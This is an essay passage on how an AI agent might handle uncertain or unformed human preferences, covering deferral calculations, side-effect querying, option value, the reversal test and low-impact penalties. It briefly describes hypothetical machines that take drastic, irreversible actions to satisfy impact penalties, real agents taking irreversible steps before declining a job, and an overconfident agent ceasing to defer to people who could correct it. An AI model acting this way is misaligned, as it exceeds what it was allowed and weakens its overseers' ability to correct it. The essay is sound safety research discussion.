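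How much deferring is worth depends on how often the person is right. Let a change to the night sky be worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, compared with leaving things alone. Making the change without asking is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

on average, so the agent would do better to leave the sky alone, which is worth 0. But it could also ask somebody who gives the right answer with probability r, and do as they say.

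| | Person is right (probability r) | Person is wrong (probability 1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| Change is good (0.6) | Says yes: +1 | Says no: 0 |
| Change is bad (0.4) | Says no: 0 | Says yes: −2 |

The value of deferring is then

0.6 × r × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − r) × (−2) = 1.4r − 0.8.

The expected value of following a person who is always right is 0.6, and it is 0.32 for one who is right 80 per cent of the time. It falls to zero when r, the probability that the person is right, is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. Someone who tosses a coin has an r of 0.5, which gives −0.1, so the agent would do better to leave the sky alone than to follow them.

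Bayes' rule explains the limit. The change is worth making only if the agent is more than two-thirds sure that it is good. The agent starts out 60 per cent sure, and a yes from somebody who is guessing at random doesn't change that. A yes from somebody who is right 70 per cent of the time raises the agent's confidence to about 78 per cent, which is enough. Asking more people doesn't help if they are all guessing, because the majority answer is then random too. Survey answers about unfamiliar things can depend on the wording or on an arbitrary number, so r could plausibly be close to 0.5 for questions about planets.

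A confident machine also has less reason to defer. If it were 95 per cent sure that the change was good, acting alone would be worth 0.85 and deferring would be worth 1.05r − 0.1, so deferring would be better only if the person were right more than about 90 per cent of the time. That is fine if the confidence is justified, but a program that had mistaken missing data for indifference could be very confident and wrong, and it would stop deferring to the people who could correct it.

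The calculation also assumes that the change is already good or bad for the person who answers, which is true of someone with a latent preference. If the postman has no preference, and the change has no other effects, there isn't yet a +1 or a −2 for his answer to match, so his r is undefined rather than low.

If r were redefined as the chance that his answer matches how he will feel ten years after the change, both yes and no could count as right, because he may learn to like whatever he gets.

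### Authority without an answer

Parents who haven't thought of a name for their baby have no preference about it, so a hospital that registered one without asking them wouldn't be going against anything they wanted. They would still be furious, and rightly, because the name was theirs to choose, even if they had meant to pick one at random out of a hat.

If people have the same kind of authority over the sky, the agent has a reason to ask them that doesn't depend on accuracy. We could include this in the calculation by giving some value *a* to people making the decision themselves. Following a coin-tosser is then worth −0.1 + *a*, and the agent should do it if *a* is more than 0.1.

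Adding the values up like this means that authority is outweighed when enough is at stake. If a bad change were worth −20 instead of −2, following a coin-tosser would be worth −3.7 + a, and people's authority would have to be worth thirty-seven times as much as before to justify it. Someone who thinks of authority as a right will say that it shouldn't be weighed against outcomes at all. That is convincing about the baby's name, where the worst outcome is a silly name, but much less so if the postman is tossing a coin over whether to risk the Earth's climate.

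The two cases differ because a decision about the climate depends mostly on facts, and having authority over a question doesn't make anyone right about the facts. If moving Venus might disturb the Earth's orbit, the agent should ask an astronomer rather than rely on the postman's vote. People do have authority over how much to care about Venus once they know what moving it would do. Nobody else is better placed to decide that for them, even if they haven't decided yet.

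The harder objection is that parents have authority over a baby's name because it is their child, and none of the eight billion people who share the sky has that relation to Jupiter. Nadia has authority over her own attitude to darkness, but not over her neighbour's view of the stars. So each person can claim only a share in a common decision. This is weaker than a parent's right, but it is still enough to rule out a company or a machine deciding the matter for itself on the grounds that nobody else has decided it.

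Authority also has to include the power to delay a decision. Parents can take a few weeks to name a baby, and if the hospital treated the delay as permission to choose a name itself, the parents wouldn't really have had the choice.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Nobody could answer questions about every feature of the solar system, so an agent that defers to people has to ask selectively. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how a robot could do this. The robot classes each feature of its surroundings as free (it knows it may change it), locked (it knows it may not) or unknown. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

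In their example, the robot has to cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The other routes go through a door the robot would have to open, and two of them also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot finds its best route for each possible set of answers and notes what those routes would change. This gives it four features to ask about: the carpet, the door and two boxes. It doesn't need to ask about a third box or an outside door, because none of those routes would change them.

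If the robot can ask about only a few features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how much better off it would have been if it had asked something else. For example, a robot that wants to light a town can ask one question and already has permission for a weak plan worth 2. Mirrors would be worth 10 but would hide the stars. Taller street lamps would be worth 7 but would spoil the look of the old streets.

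If it asks about the stars, the worst case is that people refuse when they would have allowed the lamps. It then gets 2 when it could have had 7, a regret of 5. If it asks about the streets, the worst case is that people refuse when they would have allowed the mirrors, and the regret is 8. So it should ask about the stars.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler rule was largest when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only some of them. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers a robot that doesn't know of any safe plan. The robot tries to find one, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible.

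The method assumes that the user has already decided whether each feature is free or locked, so it has no category for a carpet she has never thought about. The robot would also accept permission to change Venus from someone with no authority over it, just as it would accept an owner's permission to change a carpet. An agent dealing with the sky would need to keep a feature locked while people are undecided about it.

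Even so, the idea of a relevant feature is useful when preferences are unformed. If asking can create a preference, an agent that asks about everything will create many preferences needlessly. An agent with no plan that would move Jupiter has no reason to ask about it. The method could also ask fewer questions if it dropped an assumption that Zhang and colleagues make for simplicity, that an answer about one feature gives no information about another. For example, if someone wants wild things left alone, the agent doesn't need to ask them about each planet separately.

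### People now and people later

The agent must decide which effects count before it can apply the seemingly fair rule that those most affected get the largest say. If only sleep and safety count, the people most affected by a mirror live in the five-kilometre patch it lights. If the view counts, everyone who looks up at night is affected, and astronomers more than most. If beliefs about the heavens count, the Navajo were among those most affected by ashes on the Moon that they could never have seen. An agent that counted only physical effects would have excluded the last two groups before consulting anyone.

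Later generations will live with a changed sky for longest, and there will probably be more of them, but they will also have grown used to it. If the mirrors go up, people born in 2100 will learn to tell the time by them and may be upset by a proposal to take them down, but if the mirrors never go up, they may be equally upset by a proposal to launch them.

This is the problem of the two postmen again, with whole populations in place of simulations. Everyone born under the mirrors has lived under the bright sky first. They could all visit a planetarium to see the old stars and still prefer what they grew up with, as the second postman did. Their agreement would be weak evidence in favour of the mirrors, because they would all have had the same experiences in the same order. An agent that counted their approval in advance could justify any change people can get used to.

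The agent would learn more from people's complaints. If people who had always lived with the mirrors still wanted them gone, habit couldn't explain it, and the agent should take that as strong evidence against the mirrors. Likewise, if people with dark skies kept asking for light, the agent should take that as strong evidence in favour of light.

People alive now are no more neutral, since they grew up with the present sky. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified by interracial marriage, but that would not have justified preventing it. Present dismay at a sky full of mirrors could be a similar prejudice. But interracial marriage is a choice people make about their own lives, whereas nobody living under the mirrors could avoid them.

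Only living people can make today's decision, so an agent can't wait for the approval of people not yet born. Yudkowsky thought some of the key decisions rightly belong to people now, but "not beyond the rethinking of future generations". On that view, the people of Nadia's town can decide whether to have mirrors in their own time. They have a much weaker claim to decide for people born in 2100, who could form their own view of the stars only if they could still see them.

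## Is leaving things as they are a safe default?

If people born in 2100 can form their own view of the stars only by seeing them, an obvious option for an agent that doesn't know what people want is to do nothing yet. Under a conservative default, the agent leaves a thing as it is until there is good reason to think that people want it changed. This rule seems to need no information about people's preferences, so it would suit an agent that has found none.

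### What waiting is worth

The main argument for waiting comes from economists' work on wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that could never be returned to its wild state once developed, and whose value as wilderness was uncertain. They found that keeping the land wild is worth more than an ordinary calculation suggests, because whoever keeps it can learn more and decide later. Claude Henry had the same idea in the same year. Economists call the extra amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

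Suppose an agent can permanently brighten the night sky, for a total benefit of 2. Doing so would destroy the dark sky, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4, and the agent will learn which in ten years. Brightening the sky now is worth 2. Never brightening it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4, which is also 2, so the two options tie in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

But the agent could wait. If the dark sky proves worthless, the agent brightens it then and gains only 1, having missed ten years of benefits. If the dark sky proves to be worth 4, the agent keeps it. Waiting is therefore worth

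0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5.

The extra 0.5 is the one-in-two chance that the agent will want to make the late change, multiplied by that change's value of 1. It doesn't come from a dislike of risk.

Waiting isn't always best. If brightening the sky had a benefit of 3 now and still only 1 later, the agent should do it at once. The argument for waiting also holds only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present. Launching a single test mirror that falls out of orbit within a year is not irreversible, and it might be a way to learn.

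The example assumes that people already have a latent preference that the agent can discover. If the postman has none yet, he may form one during those ten years. The calculation is the same either way, as long as he is equally likely to end up at 0 or 4 and nothing the agent does in the meantime changes those odds.

It changes if waiting affects what he comes to want. Suppose people grow fond of whichever sky they live under, so that after ten more years of darkness there is a 90 per cent chance that the dark sky will be worth 4. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. The same assumption applies to the bright sky. If people living under mirrors are 90 per cent likely to value them at 4, and otherwise at 0, brightening the sky now is worth 3.6 rather than 2. The advantage of waiting shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, because there is only a one in ten chance that anybody will want to use the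 option the agent kept open.

So the argument for waiting holds to the extent that people form their preferences about the sky independently of the one they live under, for example by arguing about it or visiting a planetarium. If an agent does nothing for ten years and never asks anyone anything, that doesn't count as waiting to learn.

### Keeping things because they exist

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. He thought we can also value it because of its relation to us. He treated a third idea more briefly, that we should accept some things as given.

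If a company offered to replace the Milky Way with a display of mirrors that nearly everyone would find more beautiful, someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the sky should accept. Cohen's conservative might refuse, much as a parent would refuse to exchange a child for a more talented one. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection containing the essay, points out that this bias isn't absolute. A big enough improvement could therefore still justify the exchange.

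A critic can reply that the parent refuses out of love for that child, which is no reason to keep things nobody loves. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) bases the case for conservatism on such attachments. People become attached to valuable things that are part of their lives, and even to things of roughly neutral value, and breaking the attachment hurts. This would be a reason to preserve Venus for the man who has loved it all his life, but it gives little reason to preserve Jupiter's orbit.

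Cohen's own version also gives little reason to preserve the orbit. It favours keeping valuable things, and an orbital radius is only a quantity. If Jupiter moved half of one per cent closer to the Sun, it would still exist. Removing the Moon would be different, because a valuable thing would be lost. Cohen's bias also gives no reason to keep late frosts, since it covers only what has value. An agent that turned to a default because it didn't know which features of the world are valuable couldn't apply this bias.

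### The reversal test

People may also favour the present state of things only because it is the present state. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias. Their evidence includes a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent preferred the other group's cheaper supply. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

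The reversal test applies to people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse, they are claiming that the present value is better than any value near it, and they need to explain why. Most quantities can take many values, only a few of which are better than the values around them, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were among them.

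Bostrom and Ord used the test to argue for enhancing human intelligence, but it applies to any quantity that can vary continuously. Someone who objects to a brighter night sky can ask whether a darker one would also be worse. Campaigners against light pollution think it would be better, so they are not defending the present brightness and the test gives no reason to suspect them of bias. In a desert village without lamps, artificial light is already at zero and can't go lower. It isn't odd for zero to be the best amount, since the lowest value is best whenever less is always better.

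The Earth's present mean temperature, about 15°C, is harder to defend. Most people would presumably object to making the Earth three degrees warmer or three degrees cooler. Bostrom and Ord discuss four considerations that can justify objecting to both changes. They didn't think any of these worked for intelligence, but the considerations are stronger for temperature.

One reason the world as it is tends to suit people is that they adapted to it. Natural selection has probably given people about the right ratio of heart size to body size, and it has also adapted us, our crops and the animals around us to the Earth's temperature. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives oxygen as an example: people need about as much as the air contains because they evolved in it. But the fit is only rough, since people live in both Siberia and Singapore, and they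 lived through the last ice age, when the Earth was several degrees colder. Adaptation therefore explains much better why a change of twenty degrees would be dreadful than why a change of half a degree would be.

Changing the temperature would also have transition costs, even if the new temperature were better. People chose where to put farms, harbours and houses to suit the present climate. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might reasonably decline to adopt the metric system even though few people doubt that the metric system is superior. They add that people pay for a transition only once, while its benefits last.

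Risk is a reason to leave things as they are if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not a reason, because things may turn out better than expected. The present climate supports farms that feed eight billion people, so a large change in either direction would probably do more harm than good.

The fourth consideration is person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. A large change to the climate would affect who meets whom, and so who is born. On this view, the good lives of people who would exist only because of the change are no reason to make it, but harm to people alive now is a reason not to.

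Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to take account of all four at once. Suppose a natural cooling is about to lower the mean temperature by two degrees, and people cancel it with a permanent intervention that adds two. Centuries later the natural cooling ends, so the Earth will become two degrees warmer than today unless somebody removes the intervention. Anyone who would leave it in place has a strong reason to think that warming the Earth by two degrees would be good now. Most people would presumably want to remove the intervention, so their preference for the present temperature passes the test.

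The double test is less convincing about matters of taste. Suppose dust in space dims the moonlight for fifty years, and a town hires mirrors to make up for it. When the dust clears, people who have played football under the mirrors all their lives may want to keep them. Under the test, this preference is a reason to launch the mirrors today. But it could simply be habit, as it was for the postman who lived in the bright town first. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people might get used to an intervention, and think this is unlikely to matter much. They may be right about intelligence, but people may prefer a sky mostly because they are used to it.

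Bostrom and Ord also say that their subject is ethical judgement about consequences, not what people like. Unlike a Californian who misjudged how much trouble the power cuts caused, a woman who prefers the sky she grew up with hasn't made a mistake. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it.

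A population can also reject change in both directions even if no one in it is biased. If 40 people in 100 want a warmer Earth, 40 want a cooler one and 20 like it as it is, 60 will vote against each change.

### Doing nothing in chaotic weather

An agent that accepts a conservative default still has to know what counts as leaving things alone. AI safety researchers worked on this problem because they hoped it would be easier than teaching a machine everything people value. Arbital's *Low impact* explains this hope and much of what can go wrong. For example, a machine told to paint every car pink should not use self-replicating paint that keeps spreading afterwards. Nobody could list every bad side effect in advance, but "have few side effects" might be a simple enough idea for a machine to learn.

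The simplest method is to penalise the machine for each thing it affects. But every act has some tiny effect on everything that happens later, so every plan gets the same maximum penalty. Suppose lighting a town with street lamps is worth 5, and lighting it by redirecting a storm to clear the clouds is worth 6. With a penalty of 100 on each, the machine compares −95 with −94 and redirects the storm, as it would have done with no penalty.

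Measuring how far things move, instead of counting how many move, doesn't solve the problem. Weather is chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow into large ones. A machine that paints a single car has already rearranged next year's hurricanes, so it incurs no extra penalty for sending one of them somewhere useful. The penalty might seem to work during training, while the machine's crude model of the world predicts that its actions affect very little, and then fail once the machine learns about chaos.

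A penalty for interfering that is strong enough to affect what a machine does can make things worse. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine that spreads across galaxies to keep everything on the course it would have followed if the machine had done nothing. Another cures cancer and then causes enough deaths to keep the death rate where it was. A third takes control of the weather so that its later actions will no longer disturb the weather, and so interferes completely with something the penalty was meant to protect.

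The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it matters. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses a machine that discovers its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. A measure of impact that ignores human values can therefore rank the change in orbits above the loss of everyone's lives, even though people have left almost no record of caring about orbits.

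### A fixed state or the natural course of events

Any measure of change needs a baseline, and "as things are" could mean either the present value of a quantity or whatever would happen if nobody intervened. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test uses a case where these two baselines differ.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests both kinds of penalty in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. A machine penalised for departures from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it, much as Shah and colleagues' robot broke a toy train to keep it in place, while one penalised for departures from the natural course of events leaves the sushi alone.

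The second baseline can lead a machine to undo its own work. In another of the simulated worlds, the machine earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The machine collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the machine had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the machine has no reason to put it back. They also project the results of both choices forward to catch delayed effects.

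*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses a baseline of this kind. But Naiff and Goel point out that doing nothing can be harmful, for example when a self-driving car is approaching a bend.

The two meanings of "as things are" give opposite instructions about nature:

| Event | Keep the present state | Let events take their course |
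|---|---|---|
| An asteroid is heading for the Earth | Deflect it | Let it hit |
| The climate is cooling naturally | Warm the Earth | Let it cool |
| The Moon is slowly drifting away | Hold it in place | Let it drift |
| A town switches off its street lamps | Switch them on again | Leave them off |

Nearly everyone would want the asteroid deflected and the street lamps left off, so neither rule is right in every case. The agent doesn't need a default for the asteroid, because it already knows that people want to live. The right response to the cooling depends on how fast it comes and whom it would hurt. Only the Moon's drift needs a default, since few people have any view about a few centimetres a year. Letting it drift seems better, because holding the Moon in place would be an enormous project that nobody had asked for.

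The natural course of events is hard to define once people are part of it. Marklund and colleagues use as their baseline what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, including whatever people would go on doing. An agent following that baseline would let people continue to warm the planet, while an agent that kept the climate of 1850 would have to stop them.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish catastrophic performance from merely disappointing performance by comparing the value an agent achieves with the value of the baseline and the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. In their worked example, the baseline is worth 7.8 and the other world is worth 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what made the baseline good. By this measure, an agent that watches an asteroid destroy the Earth has done no harm, since the asteroid would have hit anyway.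 This is a fair test of whether the agent was worse than having no agent, but it doesn't make inaction safe.

The baseline can also fail when there is more than one agent. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that if two machines would each finish a job the other left undone, each can calculate that its own work makes no difference. Similarly, if two companies would each launch any mirrors the other didn't, each could truthfully say that the sky would have been just as bright without its own launches.

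### Counting what remains possible

Krakovna and colleagues also changed what the machine measures. An earlier penalty depended only on how hard it was to return to the baseline, so breaking one vase counted the same as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability considers every possible state s of the world, and how much harder the machine's actions have made it to reach:

d = (1/n) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0).

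Here n is the number of states, and R(x; s) is the machine's chance of getting from x to s, usually with a discount for the time it takes. If the machine could reach ten states, and an action makes three of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.3.

This should help with chaos, because a storm in a different place leaves most kinds of weather as easy to reach as before. But reachability depends on what the machine itself can do, so a more powerful agent will count fewer things as irreversible. An agent strong enough to move Venus can also move it back, so without the discount for time, the penalty for moving it is zero, even if two generations never see the evening star.

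The average also gives every state equal weight, and somebody has to decide how finely to divide the world into states. Designers could give more weight to the states people care about. But if they inferred those weights from how people have arranged their surroundings, the planets would get no weight. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have solved the whole problem.

Alex Turner, who developed a related measure, thought it was a mistake to compare states of the world at all. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (2019) argues that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want. Failing an important exam changes little in the physical world but can matter a great deal. In *Value Impact*, Turner separates events that matter only to those with particular values from events that matter to almost anyone. Even robots that care only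 about hoarding pebbles would mind being hit by a meteor, because they couldn't hoard pebbles if it destroyed them.

This explains why nearly everyone would care about a large change to the Earth's orbit, but few would care about a small change to Jupiter's. One reader objected that a machine would need a detailed understanding of human values to measure impact in this way. Turner replied that the theory describes why people find things important, and that a safe design could work without that understanding. Turner's own method gives the machine a set of other goals and penalises it for changing its ability to achieve them. Turner agreed with another reader's suggestion that slightly wrong goals would do less damage when used this way than as the machine's main aim.

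On Turner's account, moving Venus has no impact on a postman who wants nothing from it. The move may still take away something he would later have wanted, and an impact measure won't count that loss unless it includes wants he doesn't have yet.

This work is several years old and has not produced a method that works for the real sky. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), such measures still work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because the machine has to observe the whole state of its surroundings. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses an extension of Turner's measure as one of five objectives, ranked below deferring to people and telling the truth but above the machine's task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether current AI agents know when not to act, and found that some take irreversible steps before declining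 the job, which is too late for a conservative default to help.

Marklund and colleagues define the value of an outcome by people's own preferences, and assume that people could specify them if they had enough time. This assumption is reasonable for latent preferences, but not for unformed or incomplete ones.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) don't assume that leaving things as they are is safe. Their agent tries to preserve and increase people's power to achieve many different possible goals, rather than to learn what they want. For each possible goal, it estimates the person's chance of achieving it, discounted for delay. It then squares these numbers, adds them and takes the base-2 logarithm. If a town can reliably have any one of four skies, that choice gives its people log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of power, which falls to 0 if permanent mirrors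 leave only one sky possible.

Such an agent wouldn't always leave things alone. People have never had any power over Venus, so it might offer to move the planet at their request. It would hesitate to make irreversible changes, because people couldn't undo them if they changed their minds. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where people act at random 10 per cent of the time, the agent asks them to confirm an order once before obeying it.

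This approach is the best fit so far for people who have yet to form a preference, but its results depend heavily on the list of possible goals. If the list has a million entries for exactly where Jupiter should be and a hundred about food, Jupiter's position will get almost all the weight, as it did with the machine that weighed orbits against lives. Heitzig and Potham leave the choice of goals and the level of detail open, and warn that a designer could settle on a convenient list. The work is theoretical and has yet to be tested in realistic settings.

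### Steering the weather and disturbing it

A man who flies to Spain changes next year's weather. Because of him, some hurricane will wreck a house it would otherwise have missed, and spare another. Nobody blames him for this, but most people would blame an agent that deliberately steered a hurricane into a town, even if it changed no more of the atmosphere than he did.

The main difference is how they affect people's chances. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten towns, each with a one-in-ten chance. The man's flight may change which town it strikes, but as far as anyone can tell, each town's chance is still one in ten. Steering the hurricane makes the strike certain for one town and rules it out for the other nine. One town is ruined in both cases, but only the agent has singled out a town, and its residents can demand a reason.

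Thinking about chances also helps with Arbital's objection that an agent counting only foreseeable effects might seem free to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. An agent that counts changes in probability will count the poison, because poison raises the expected number of victims even when nobody can name them. The flight, leaving aside its emissions, doesn't raise the expected number of wrecked houses. Naiff and Goel likewise think a measure of impact should cover only what the agent can predict to some degree, because even lifting a finger may eventually change who is born.

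Steering the weather can be better than leaving it to chance. If the agent sends the hurricane out to sea, all ten towns are safe, and it would be perverse to prefer the natural storm. But the agent is then responsible for the next hurricane too. Doing nothing wouldn't make it as innocent as the man on the plane, because leaving a storm alone is a choice for anyone who could have turned it.

Often an agent can't send harmful weather somewhere it would affect no one. Rain steered away from one farm may fall on another, and people may then prefer chance to the agent's decision, even if the expected damage is the same, because chance is impartial. This preference is about who controls the weather, so an agent could violate it without making the weather worse on average.

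An agent that moved a planet could hardly claim that the effects were too chaotic to predict. Astronomers can calculate Jupiter's path far into the future, whereas nobody can say which storms a flight will cause a year later. An agent that deliberately pushed Jupiter would know roughly where the planet was going, and would be steering it.
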